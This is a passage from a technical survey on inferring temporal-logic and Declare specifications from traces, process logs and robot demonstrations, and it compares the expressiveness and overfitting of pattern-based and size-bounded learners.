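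Etumi and colleagues' new Keep-Out-Zone pattern makes a small but important change to the Future Avoidance pattern in Menghi's catalogue. Under Future Avoidance, G(a → G ¬l), the robot may never be at l once a has happened. Keep-Out-Zone, G(a → ¬l), forbids l only while a is true. It is the weaker pattern, because G includes the present step, although Etumi and colleagues describe it as the stricter one. If a robot must stay out of a workshop while carrying fuel, Future Avoidance would ban it from the workshop forever after its first load. An accepted trace in which the robot puts down the fuel and then enters would show that Future Avoidance was the wrong choice.

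### Requirements missing from the samples

All these samples favour requirements that suit formal tools. *Survey of Property Specifications*, the web page for Dwyer's survey, says the group asked for requirements that existing tools might verify. It also invites further contributions, typically ones that restrict the occurrence or order of states and events. Occurrence and order are the two main branches of the catalogue.

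The Spectra sample has a similar bias. Spectra accepts only GR(1), a fragment of LTL that covers conditions on the initial state, safety conditions (roughly, what must never go wrong) and liveness conditions (roughly, what must keep happening). The 1,216 formulas therefore could not include a requirement outside GR(1). Menghi and colleagues also left missions with explicit time requirements for later work.

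Etumi and colleagues interviewed five experts, whose answers suggest what such samples miss. The experts observed that real requirements are rarely completely deterministic, but only 2 of the 116 in the sample included a probability. One expected rules for restoring a lost connection to need time limits, which none of the sample's rules had. Several noted that a robot might be allowed to enter a forbidden zone briefly. They also wanted to write rules about every robot in a swarm, which requires quantifiers that LTL doesn't have.

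*Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO* contrasts Dwyer's patterns, which concern only order, with the later real-time patterns of Konrad and Cheng (2005), which can set a time limit, such as five time units. According to *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns*, studies found pattern catalogues expressive enough for automotive requirements, but experts in formal methods did the formalising in every study.

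Even when a catalogue can express a requirement, the available tools may not support it. In *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2022) extended their approach to quantities such as probabilities. Their language could express over 95% of the quantitative requirements in a set of recent papers, but they could automatically translate only 75% of those, or about 71% of the total, into a logic that verification tools accept. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL* (Vogel, 2022) reports that the widely used checker UPPAAL accepts only basic formulas without nesting, which makes many real-time patterns unusable unless someone builds extra automata by hand.

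Some of the same limits appear in research on AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal logic is the dominant way to specify the behavior of LLM agents, although its standard versions can't express probabilities. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a different difficulty with rules such as "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on the context, and formal policy languages can't define it. The temporal part of this rule is the Absence pattern, but matching the rule to that pattern assumes that someone has already supplied a proposition that is true exactly when the agent shares sensitive data, and a learner couldn't use the pattern without one.

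In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined instruction files for AI coding agents in 64 popular software projects and extracted 1,361 rules. Language models labelled the rules, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. For 83% of the rules, a computer could in principle observe whether an agent follows them. But nearly three-quarters of these depended on details of the project or the current task, such as which command runs "the full test suite". Someone has to settle such details before a learner can record the traces.

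### From single requirements to whole tasks

Most tasks have several requirements, and the language cannot fully specify a task if even one of them is inexpressible. If each requirement has a 92% chance of being expressible, independently of the others, the probability that all ten requirements of a task are expressible is 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. At the 85% that Menghi and colleagues found for English requirements, that probability is about 0.20.

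The chances may not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Suppose ten tasks have ten requirements each, and 8 of the 100 requirements don't fit. The language can express nine of the tasks if all 8 belong to the same task, but only two if they belong to eight different tasks. Misfits would concentrate in a few tasks if, say, one application needed time limits throughout, and would spread out if most tasks combined ordinary rules with one unusual one.

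Menghi and colleagues' figures for the 11 Spectra applications suggest that the requirements the patterns could not express are concentrated in a few applications. Of these 66 requirements, 47 came from one application. Six applications had none, including two with 22 and 32 requirements in total. If each requirement had independently had the same chance of being inexpressible, only two or three applications would be expected to have none. But 11 applications from one tool are a small sample, and four of the six applications without any had five requirements or fewer in total.

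In the coding-agent study, Zheng and colleagues found that only 16% of the rules, such as "run tests before committing", depended on the order of events or on where data came from, but 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. A language that could describe only single events would therefore miss a small share of the rules overall, but at least one rule in most projects.

The projects had about 21 rules each on average. If every project had exactly that many and the rules were independent, about 98% of projects would have a rule of this kind. The lower figure of 81% could mean that these rules are concentrated in certain projects, but it could also mean that some projects have very few rules. Many of these rules concern routine work that nearly every project does, such as testing and committing, which would tend to raise the figure.

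When a language can express only nine of a task's ten requirements, a learner may return those nine joined with "and". As with the robot's Response formula, only a rejected trace can reveal the mistake, and here the trace must violate only the missing requirement. Even then, a learner that can combine patterns freely can often exclude that trace by adding an unrelated constraint, so the gap in the language goes unnoticed.

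## Declare constraints discovered from process logs

Unlike most LTL learners, many programs that analyse business processes search a short catalogue of patterns. They perform process discovery, which means inferring a model of a process from an event log. The log is an information system's record of the cases it has handled, such as insurance claims. Each case gives one trace, and each step of a trace is exactly one event. Logs contain almost only behaviour that occurred, so if a sequence of events is missing, the company may forbid it or it may not have happened yet.

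### Models that are too loose or too strict

Van der Aalst's *On the Representational Bias in Process Mining* uses a log of 1,391 requests for compensation to show how discovery can go wrong. One possible model accepts every sequence that starts with registering the request and ends with paying or rejecting it. It is simple and fits the whole log, but it underfits because it also accepts sequences that look nothing like the recorded ones. Another model accepts only the 21 different traces in the log. It overfits because the next thousand requests would probably include a sequence that isn't among them. In temporal logic, the same two extremes were the formula `true` and the exact list of examples.

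Van der Aalst judges models by four criteria: fitness (accepting the traces in the log), precision (not accepting too much else), generalisation (accepting future traces of the same process) and simplicity. *Process Mining* notes that the same model can both overfit and underfit, with some parts allowing only what the log contains and others allowing far more than the evidence supports.

The result depends partly on the program's representational bias. *Towards Improving the Representational Bias of Process Mining*, by van der Aalst, Buijs and van Dongen, defines this as the set of models the program can return, which is its hypothesis space. The α-algorithm, for example, returns Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move as events happen. Each event appears only once in these nets, and they have no invisible steps. Given 20 copies of the trace abc and 30 of ac, the algorithm returns a net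 that accepts only abc and so rejects 30 of the 50 traces it was built from. No net of this kind accepts exactly these two traces. Declare can describe them exactly by requiring that a comes first, c comes last and no event happens twice.

A representational bias can also exclude models that nobody would want. Van der Aalst, Buijs and van Dongen found that most of the models their earlier programs considered had faults such as getting stuck halfway through a case. They therefore restricted the search to process trees, which can always finish. A process tree combines smaller processes in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or in loops. Removing faulty models makes the search easier without excluding a correct description of a working process, as long as some tree can express it.

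### The main Declare templates

*Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali) lists 18 common Declare templates, which derive from a catalogue of temporal logic patterns. The seven below are enough to show how discovery works.

| Constraint | LTLf formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Init(a) | a | a is the first event |
| Existence(a) | F a | a happens at least once |
| Response(a, b) | G(a → F b) | a b follows every a |
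| Alternate Response(a, b) | G(a → X(¬a U b)) | a b follows every a before the next a |
| Chain Response(a, b) | G(a → X b) | a b follows every a immediately |
| Precedence(a, b) | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b | no b comes before the first a |
| Not Co-Existence(a, b) | ¬(F a ∧ F b) | a and b never happen in the same trace |

A Declare specification is a set of these constraints, and a trace must satisfy all of them. Unlike a flowchart, which allows only the paths drawn in it, the specification allows anything that no constraint forbids. A discovery program, called a miner, can combine constraints freely, so it searches the very large space of conjunctions described earlier.

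### From a log to a list of constraints

Suppose a log contains the traces abc, acb and abbc. The process also has a cancellation event, d, which happens not to occur in the log.

The miner first fills the blanks in each template with every combination of events. Seven templates and four events give 62 different constraints. It then checks every constraint against every trace and finds 25 that hold in all three. Ten of these concern only a, b and c:

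- Init(a)
- Existence(a), Existence(b) and Existence(c)
- Response(a, b) and Response(a, c)
- Alternate Response(a, b) and Alternate Response(a, c)
- Precedence(a, b) and Precedence(a, c)

The other 15 mention d and hold only because d never occurs. Response(d, b), for example, requires a b after every d, and the log has no d to test this. Such a constraint holds vacuously. Keeping vacuous constraints can do harm. Chain Response(d, a) and Chain Response(d, b) both hold vacuously, but the event right after d can't be both a and b, so a model with both constraints forbids d (cancellation) altogether.

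The miner then filters the constraints by support and confidence. A trace activates a constraint if it contains the event that triggers the requirement, which for Response(d, b) is d. Support is the share of all traces that both activate and satisfy the constraint, and confidence is the share of activating traces that satisfy it. Response(d, b) has zero support, so the miner drops it. If a log of 1,000 cases had two cancellations, each followed by a refund, Response(cancellation, refund) would have a confidence of 1 but a support of only 0.002.

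These definitions vary between tools. *DisCoveR* (Back, Slaats and colleagues, 2020) reports that the miner MINERful counts vacuous traces towards support, then multiplies support by the share of traces that activate the constraint to get confidence. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Declare Miner* page describes separate thresholds for the share of traces that satisfy a constraint and the share that also activate it. By default, the tool requires every trace to satisfy a constraint, but none has to activate it.

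Filtering by activation does not remove every constraint that holds by accident. Not Co-Existence(a, d) also holds only because the log contains no cancellation, but if a miner treats either event as an activation, every trace activates the constraint and its support is 1.

Finally, the miner removes redundant constraints. Init(a) implies Existence(a), Precedence(a, b) and Precedence(a, c). Each Alternate Response constraint implies the matching Response constraint and, because a always occurs, the existence of its second event. So Init(a), Alternate Response(a, b) and Alternate Response(a, c) imply all ten constraints.

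Alternate Response differs from Response only when a happens more than once, which it never does in this log, so the log doesn't show whether two a's may share one b. The miner keeps Alternate Response, the stronger constraint, and so rejects the trace aabc without evidence. The robot's owner faced the same question about two pickups and one delivery, and had to reject a trace to settle it.

A fourth trace, bac, violates four of the ten constraints. It starts with b, which violates Init(a) and Precedence(a, b), and no b follows its a, which violates Response(a, b) and Alternate Response(a, b). A miner that requires only 75% support would keep all ten, since each holds in at least three of the four traces, and so would treat bac as noise. We can't tell from the log whether bac was a mistake or a rare but legitimate case.

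### Why simple constraints still overfit

If a miner keeps every constraint that holds in the log, it returns the strictest model its templates can express. A new trace must then satisfy all the constraints, including those that held only by chance.

Suppose a miner tests 1,000 constraints that are not real rules, and each fails in 1% of legitimate traces. The probability that a given constraint holds in all 40 traces of a log is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so the miner keeps about 669 of them. If their failures are independent, a new legitimate trace has an over 99% chance of violating at least one. With 300 traces, the miner would keep about 49, and the model would still reject 39% of legitimate traces. Real constraints overlap, which lowers these rejection rates, but the example shows that many individually plausible rules can together make a very poor model.

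Back and colleagues saw this in tests with data from the Process Discovery Contest 2019. The organisers generated logs from ten known models, and each training log had 40 traces. One miner started with every possible constraint and removed only those that the log violated. It kept between 641 and 2,376 constraints per process and accepted just 27 of about 450 legal test traces. Its overall accuracy was still 50.4% because about half the test traces were illegal. Back and colleagues' own miner, DisCoveR, kept between 136 and 447 constraints and classified 96.1% of the traces correctly.

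Both miners return DCR Graphs, a notation related to Declare in which events can also switch other events on and off. The language alone doesn't explain the difference. DisCoveR considers fewer kinds of model and deletes constraints that seem redundant, even when this makes the model slightly more permissive. Back and colleagues describe this as restricting the hypothesis space, and note that a smaller space can often produce fewer errors on new data even when it excludes the true model.

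MINERful, which does use Declare, shows the trade-off more gradually. Back and colleagues ran it with limits on the number of constraints it could return:

| Limit on constraints | Illegal traces accepted | Legal traces rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 1 | 89.9% |
| 500 | 47 | 24 | 92.1% |

Accuracy changed little because the extra constraints excluded more traces of both kinds. Companies might prefer the longer list for detecting fraud and the shorter one for blocking transactions automatically.

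Allowing for noise when discovering Declare constraints can make the resulting model stricter. In *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things*, Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021) ran Declare Miner on a generated log of loan applications. It returned 514 constraints when each had to hold in every trace, and 1,031 when each had to hold in at least 80% of traces. Lowering the threshold keeps real rules that a few bad traces violate, but it also adds rules that some legitimate cases break.

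People can remove some of these accidental rules because each constraint is short enough to read. Back and colleagues report that a Danish company, DCR Solutions, built DisCoveR into its modelling tool. Its consultants ask clients whether the suggested constraints hold, such as whether approval really is a condition for providing documentation. The company has the informal impression that this makes modelling easier, but Back and colleagues did not measure whether it makes the models more accurate.

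### Learning from rejected traces

NegDis, a program by Chesani and colleagues, uses rejected traces to decide which constraints to keep. It finds all the constraints that hold in every accepted trace, then lists which of these constraints each rejected trace violates. From these, it chooses a set that excludes as many rejected traces as possible, preferring either the most general set or the simplest.

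In the example log, suppose the user accepts the first three traces and rejects bac. Four of the ten constraints exclude bac. Init(a) is stricter than Precedence(a, b), and Alternate Response(a, b) is stricter than Response(a, b), so the most general choices are Precedence(a, b) and Response(a, b). Either one is enough to exclude bac, but the user's labels don't determine which to choose. The choice affects other traces, since Precedence accepts ac and rejects bab, while Response does the opposite.

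Chesani and colleagues compared NegDis with Declare Miner on three real logs. In a log from an Italian cervical cancer screening centre, an expert had labelled each case by whether it followed the protocol. The other two logs covered hospital patients with sepsis and loan applications. In these, the researchers labelled the slower cases as rejected, using either the mean or the median duration as the cut-off. They required both programs to accept all the other cases.

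| Log and cut-off | NegDis constraints | Declare Miner constraints | Rejected traces excluded by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 4 | 323 | 100% |
| Sepsis, mean | 8 | 210 | 4.25% |
| Sepsis, median | 14 | 202 | 26.86% |
| Loans, mean | 12 | 514 | 1.42% |
| Loans, median | 22 | 532 | 36.59% |

NegDis needed far fewer constraints than Declare Miner to exclude the same share of rejected traces, partly because the researchers turned off Declare Miner's check for vacuous constraints.

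The last column also measures how well Declare suits the task. Declare Miner looks for every constraint that holds in the accepted traces, so a conjunction of the same templates can exclude few, if any, more rejected traces without also excluding an accepted one. About 63% of the slower loan applications therefore seem impossible to separate from the faster ones in Declare. This is unsurprising, because two cases can have the same events in the same order and take different amounts of time. Without the rejected traces, the miner would have returned the same 532 constraints, and nothing would have shown that they fail to exclude most slow cases.

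These percentages come from the same logs that the programs learned from, so they do not show how well the models generalise. Chesani and colleagues tested generalisation only on the 157-trace screening log, using five-fold cross-validation. NegDis classified 97.57% of traces correctly in its simplest-set version and 97.38% in its most general version. DecMiner, an earlier program that also uses rejected traces, scored 97.44%, and Declare Miner scored 96.79%.

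The gap between the best and worst results is about one trace. Most of Declare Miner's errors were legitimate cases that its long list of constraints excluded, as expected from overfitting, but the effect was far smaller than in the contest. Using rejected traces made the model much shorter but only slightly more accurate.

### Rules that Declare cannot express

Adding a constraint to a Declare specification can only exclude more traces. This makes it hard to offer a choice between two whole policies. Suppose every case must follow at least one of two rules: an inspection follows every claim, or an audit follows every payment. In LTLf this is

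Response(claim, inspection) ∨ Response(payment, audit)

The trace "claim; payment; letter" breaks both rules. If a set of Declare constraints expressed the choice, at least one of them would have to reject this trace. But each standard constraint names at most two events and treats all the others alike, which leads to a contradiction:

1. If the constraint does not name the claim, it also rejects the trace with some other unnamed event in the claim's place. That trace contains no claim, so it satisfies the first rule and the constraint should accept it. The constraint must therefore name the claim.
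2. For the same reason, it must name the payment.
3. It can't name anything else, so it can't distinguish a letter from an inspection. It therefore also rejects "claim; payment; inspection", which satisfies the first rule.

Declare has a choice template, but it offers a choice between two events, not between two rules. For example, it can require an inspection or an audit at some point.

A miner does not flag this problem. If 80% of cases follow the first rule and the rest follow only the second, a miner that requires every trace to satisfy a constraint drops both rules, so it accepts cases that break both. With an 80% threshold, the miner keeps the first rule and rejects the 20% of legitimate cases that follow only the second.

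Declare also cannot express counting modulo two. For example, it cannot require a worker to press a machine's switch an even number of times, so that the switch ends in its original position. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines a Declare model as a set of LTLf constraints, so Declare can express only what LTLf can. In a trace of only presses, whether a formula is true at a given step depends only on how many steps remain. A formula without temporal operators has the same value at every step, and each level of nested temporal operators can distinguish at most one more step from the end. A formula of temporal depth d therefore has the same value for d + 1 presses as for d + 2, although only one of those numbers is even.

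Many process rules also depend on information that the events leave out, such as the amount of a loan. In the contest, the miner that kept every possible constraint still accepted 20 illegal traces. All 20 came from four processes whose logs included extra data that the miners did not use. This suggests that no rule about the order of events in the miner's language would have excluded those traces.

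### New templates and hybrid models

Some researchers have extended the templates in response. Back and colleagues list versions of Declare with time limits and with conditions on data, which address rules about durations and loan amounts. Other versions let a blank stand for several events, so that either an inspection or an audit can answer a claim. This puts the "or" inside one constraint rather than between two constraints. Even with such branching, *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data*, a 2019 thesis, gives two different logs from which a miner returns the same model, because every *a* in both logs has a *b* somewhere after it.

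Metaconstraints, which concern whether a process satisfies or violates other constraints, can express the choice between policies. For example, "if a case breaks the first rule, it must satisfy the second" means the same as requiring at least one of the two. Allowing such choices can require only moderately more examples. The 90 Response constraints over ten events form 4,005 pairs that can be joined with "or". Allowing a learner to return either one constraint or one such pair raises the earlier bound from 150 to 227 labelled traces. The space would grow much faster if the learner could combine these pairs freely.

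Back and colleagues say that the developers of DCR Graphs created the language after Declare proved too inexpressive for some industrial cases. DCR Graphs can model the switch with two events that both appear in the log as a press. The first event switches itself off, switches the second on and makes the second compulsory. The second switches itself off and the first back on. Only one of them can happen at any time, and the case can end only after an even number of presses. However, the DisCoveR miner creates just one event for each activity in the log, so its hypothesis space excludes this model even though the language can express it.

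Hybrid models combine constraints with a procedural model. Back and colleagues mention earlier miners that place Declare models inside process trees or mix them with Petri nets. *Imposing Rules in Process Discovery*, by Norouzifar, Dees and van der Aalst (2024), instead uses Declare rules to guide the search for a procedural model. Their miner builds a process tree by repeatedly dividing the events into two groups and deciding whether the groups occur in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or in a loop. The rules, which can come from an expert or another miner, eliminate some of these divisions. For example, Response(a, b) prevents the miner from putting b's group before a's group in a sequence.

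In one real log, an ordinary miner arranged three final outcomes (accepted, cancelled and denied) in sequence, although only one can happen. A Not Co-Existence rule excludes that arrangement. But process trees can't represent every Declare rule, so the rules may eliminate every possible division at some step. The miner then ignores them and chooses from all the divisions, even though the user set the rules as hard restrictions.

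*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* presents an algorithm for translating in the other direction, from a Petri net that can always finish a case to a Declare specification. The tests included nets mined from real logs, but they measured memory and running time, not how well the specifications classify new cases.

*On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser combination for business systems in which AI makes some of the decisions. Several models run side by side, each covering some of the events. A trace passes only if every model accepts what is left after removing the events that model doesn't cover.

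In one example, one Petri net contains the event B, and another allows K at most once, followed by L. A Declare constraint requires a K after every B. If K happens first, B can no longer happen, because it would require a second K. Neither net alone forbids B after K, so someone reviewing the models one at a time could miss the restriction.

As in Declare, adding a model can only exclude more behaviour, because every model must accept the trace. But a single model can contain a procedure with its own choices and loops, so it can express rules that Declare's templates cannot.

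Alman and colleagues suggest discovering such combinations by mining Declare constraints and then replacing groups of them with equivalent Petri nets, which they call "pockets of rigidity" within an otherwise flexible model. The replacement makes the model easier to read but doesn't change which traces it accepts. Any accidental constraints the miner found would therefore remain, as would any gaps left by the original templates.

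## Robot tasks inferred from demonstrations

Robot demonstrations, like process logs, consist mostly or entirely of traces of acceptable behaviour, but there are usually far fewer of them, perhaps ten where a log has a thousand. The learner has to return a specification stricter than `true` without turning every coincidence in the demonstrations into a rule. One method does this by allowing only three kinds of rule but any number of each, and another by allowing any LTLf formula up to a fixed size.

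### Three templates and a choice of orderings

Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced the first method in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) and extended it to rejected traces in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023). A formula in their language uses "and" to join clauses from three templates, which they based on Dwyer and colleagues' patterns.

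| Template | Formula | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G t | hands stay clear of the centrepiece |
| Completion | c → F s | if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon goes on the table |
| Order | c → (¬s′ U s) | the large plate goes down before the small one |

The condition c concerns only the first step, so it can describe the menu but not something that changes halfway through. The user supplies the propositions and lists of candidate conditions and subtasks, and the learner selects which clauses to include. It assigns each formula a probability by multiplying a prior weight by a likelihood, which measures how well the formula explains the demonstrations.

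The three priors differ in the orderings they allow:

| Prior | Allowed orderings | Number for five subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | one fixed sequence of all the subtasks | 120 |
| Sets of chains | separate sequences, with no order between them | 501 |
| Forest | branching sequences, where several subtasks can follow the same one | 1,296 |

A prior that gives an ordering zero probability is a hard restriction. Suppose a robot must visit waypoints 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and waypoints 2 and 4 at any time. A chain has to put 2 and 4 in the sequence, so it can't express this task, but the other two priors can. If a cloth must go on the table before the plate and the glass, which can go in either order, only the forest can express the task.

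Allowing forests instead of chains raises the bound for a finite hypothesis space by only 48 examples when ε and δ are both 0.05. Forests still exclude some common tasks, because each subtask can have only one immediate predecessor. For example, if a robot must load two boxes, in either order, before closing a van, closing the van depends on both loading steps.

### A likelihood that favours strict formulas

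Suppose every demonstration visits the five waypoints in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The partly ordered task allows 20 sequences, and the chain allows one. If the demonstrator chooses at random among the acceptable sequences, each demonstration is 20 times as probable under the chain, and three demonstrations together are 8,000 times as probable. This is an example of the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on concept learning. When two hypotheses both fit the examples, each new example adds support for the one that allows fewer possibilities.

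The likelihood calculation uses the number of clauses in a formula because counting the behaviours the formula allows is usually impractical. It treats each clause as a fair coin toss, so N clauses are all true with probability 2^(−N). An extra clause therefore doubles the likelihood for each demonstration that satisfies it, so ten such demonstrations multiply the likelihood by 1,024. A demonstration that violates the formula lowers the formula's likelihood but doesn't rule it out.

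The coin-toss assumption makes accidental rules look better supported than they are. If 95% of random behaviour satisfies a clause, ten satisfying demonstrations should favour it by a factor of about 1.7, but the assumption gives 1,024. The assumption also overrates long chains. A chain of five subtasks has ten ordered pairs, so each demonstration favours it by a factor of 1,024, even though only 120 sequences are possible. The prior adds to the problem by including each candidate for the first two templates with probability 0.8.

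Still, some preference for strict formulas is necessary. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues compared this likelihood with one that gives the same score to every formula a demonstration satisfies. The second likelihood favoured simple formulas that fitted all the demonstrations but captured little of the task.

### Waypoints and dinner tables

In their synthetic tests, an agent moves around a plane with five threats to avoid and four or five waypoints to visit. In the first scenario, it must visit four waypoints in a fixed order. The sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact formula given enough demonstrations, but the forest prior had not done so after 30 demonstrations. The second scenario is the partly ordered task above, and both priors placed the correct formula among their five most probable with ten or more demonstrations. The third scenario has no required order, and both priors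 ranked the correct formula first with ten or more demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues did not run the chain prior on the partly ordered task, because it excludes the correct formula. It would probably have failed visibly, since any chain fits only one of the 20 acceptable sequences when every waypoint is accessible. If the demonstrations were spread evenly over those sequences, the learner's best formula would reject about 95% of the demonstrations.

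The forest prior tended to add orderings that the task did not require. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards longer chains, but their published settings imply the opposite. For five subtasks, a formula drawn from the forest prior has about 1.3 ordered pairs on average, against 5.2 for sets of chains. A more likely cause is that forests are flexible enough to fit more of the orderings that occur by chance in the demonstrations. If the large plate, small plate and bowl form a chain, a forest can add "large plate before fork" as a side branch. With sets of chains, the fork would have to join that chain, which would also fix its order relative to the small plate and bowl.

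In a real task, six people set a dinner table 71 times with up to eight pieces, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. The correct specification has 12 clauses: one to stay clear of the centrepiece, eight completions, and three orderings for the large plate, small plate and bowl. With sets of chains, the correct formula was among the five most probable for every sample size. The 2018 paper makes the stronger claim that the model identified the correct formula in all cases. With forests and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke that rule.

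Shah and colleagues point out that extra orderings don't make a robot behave incorrectly, since it can follow them and still set the table properly. This is true if the robot uses the formula to plan, but if it used the formula to monitor people, it would reject those four acceptable demonstrations.

The main result in both papers is a similarity of over 90% between the learned and correct specifications. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. The formula with the extra fork rule scores 92% (12/13). A formula that omitted the rule about the centrepiece would also score 92% (11/12), but it would let the robot knock the centrepiece over. A user therefore can't judge from a high score whether the remaining error is harmless.

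### Air-combat exercises

The 2023 paper adds a harder case, simulated air-combat exercises with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert judged whether each of 24 missions had achieved three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. Trained on both successes and failures, the sets-of-chains version had F1 scores of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on missions not used in training. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. A transformer, a type of neural network, scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.83.

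Shah and colleagues then trained both their method and the transformer on successful missions alone. The transformer accepted every mission, while their method rejected 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures. They conclude that their method vastly outperformed the transformer. But its F1 score on air superiority was 0.44, below the 0.50 that the transformer got by accepting everything, so it must have rejected many of the successful missions too.

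For the objective about losses, the learned formula correctly limited losses to 25%, but it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because these things usually happened in successful missions. A mission that turned back early without losing an aircraft would meet the objective but violate the formula. The method scored 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96 on the 24 missions it had learned from and lower on unseen missions, as one would expect from overfitting. The clauses are short enough for a commander to read them and remove any that don't belong.

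### What the reviewers questioned

NIPS's published reviews of the 2018 paper, written before the air-combat experiment existed, are mixed. One reviewer called the experiments "far too simple" and doubted that the method would scale to the video games and multi-stage robot tasks that motivated it. Another objected that the results came from single runs, even though different people demonstrate a task differently. The 2023 paper addresses the objection about simplicity and scale better than the one about single runs.

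A third reviewer asked why the three priors could not be combined into one that draws from each with probability one third. This would turn the hard restriction to chains into a soft preference. A chain's prior weight would fall to about a third of its previous value, but each demonstration doubles the advantage of a formula with one more correct clause, so two demonstrations would offset this. A user who wrongly expected a fixed sequence could then still learn the partly ordered task.

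### The strictest formula of limited size

Roy and colleagues also learn from accepted traces alone, but they don't restrict the kind of rule. Their learner takes a size limit n and returns a formula that accepts every given trace, has at most n distinct subformulas and is as strict as possible. A formula is as strict as possible if no other formula that meets the first two conditions accepts a proper subset of the traces it accepts. Several formulas can qualify, none stricter than another, and the learner returns one of them.

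The delivery robot shows how much depends on n. Suppose its owner demonstrates "pickup; deliver" and "pickup; wait; deliver".

- With a limit of two, the answer could be F deliver, or simply pickup, which means that a pickup happens at the first step. Neither connects the two events.
- With a limit of seven, the target fits within the limit, but the learner can't return it. X(G ¬pickup ∧ F deliver) also has seven subformulas and fits both traces. It requires a delivery after the first step and forbids any pickup after that step, so it strictly implies the target. A robot that made two deliveries in a row would violate it.
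- With a limit of 13, a learner that had seen only "pickup; deliver" would return a formula true of that trace and no other, because the exact description from the first section has 13 distinct subformulas.

Without a limit, the learner would always return the exact list of demonstrations, so only the limit makes it generalise. More demonstrations make a given limit safer, since the list soon becomes too long to fit within it. They also rule out formulas that are too strict. For example, one demonstration with two deliveries rules out the seven-node formula above.

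The faster of the paper's two algorithms starts from `true` and repeatedly uses a solver to find a fitting formula that rejects some trace the current one accepts. If the new formula implies the current one, it replaces it. Otherwise, the algorithm finds a trace that only the new formula accepts and requires all later candidates to reject that trace. (The paper mistakenly swaps the two formulas when describing this step.) These traces only guide the search and may be acceptable to the user. The slower algorithm relies entirely on such traces and a list of discarded formulas.

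Roy and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 accepted traces for each pattern, a size limit of ten and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as strict as the target in five cases, and the slower one did so in three. In the other cases, the learned formula accepted some behaviour that the target rejects.

Some of these failures were probably inevitable, because two of the 12 targets, as written in the full version of the paper, have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, and a limit of ten seems to exclude them. In the other cases, the search may have run out of time, or the learner may have found a formula that neither implies the target nor follows from it. The faster algorithm also compares formulas only on traces of up to eight steps, while the theoretical guarantee would require up to 2^2048 steps for a limit of ten. Roy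 and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut gives up the guarantee. Their count doesn't separate formulas that match the target from ones that are too strict, so it doesn't show how often the method found the right answer.

### Which method fails more safely

Neither method reports when its language can't express the target. Roy and colleagues' learner can always return `true`, and Shah and colleagues' learner can, except under the chain prior, leave out any clause that the demonstrations contradict. As with the robot's Response template, more accepted traces would not reveal the missing rule.

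For a task with many separate requirements, the templates fail more safely, because one inexpressible rule doesn't displace the others. Suppose the agent in the synthetic tests must also reach a charger within ten steps. No template covers time limits, but the learner can still require the agent to avoid all five threats and visit every waypoint. A size limit, however, applies to all the rules together. Avoiding the five threats takes ten distinct subformulas, the limit Roy and colleagues used, which leaves no room for any waypoint. The learner may then drop a safety rule that it could have expressed by itself, and which rule it drops depends on the search. The full partly ordered task takes 46 subformulas. A user could raise the limit that far, but with a small sample, the learner could then easily fit accidental patterns in the demonstrations.

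The size-bounded method is better for a short rule of an unexpected kind. The strictest rule that the template language can express for the delivery robot is that it must pick up and deliver at least once, with the first pickup before the first delivery. This rule accepts "pickup; pickup; deliver", and more demonstrations cannot make it stricter. With a size limit of seven, Roy and colleagues' learner can at least express the owner's rule, and demonstrations can correct answers that are too strict. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the limits of user-defined templates and suggest adding more patterns from the published catalogues.

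The Bayesian method also returns a distribution over formulas, which sometimes shows that the most probable formula may be incomplete. In the van example, one formula requires the first box to be loaded before the door closes, and another requires the same of the second box. Both fit every demonstration equally well, and they would stay equally probable however many demonstrations the robot saw. A user who looked at both could guess that the task needs both rules, but one who looked only at the most probable formula would get a single rule and might let the robot close the van with a box still outside.

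### Work from 2025 and 2026

Both methods are several years old, but *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 overview, still gives the 2018 paper as one of its two examples of learning LTL from demonstrations. It also notes that large language models have recently made it popular to translate ordinary language into temporal logic.

Recent experiments suggest that small samples and imperfect data remain a problem. In the 2025 work on stochastic systems described earlier, the learner failed to capture the required order of two events. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) considers errors in the traces themselves, such as an event missed by a faulty sensor. Its learner takes accepted and rejected traces and looks for a small formula that, for each trace, correctly classifies at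 least one version differing from the recording in at most k places. It can also leave a set share of the recordings unexplained.

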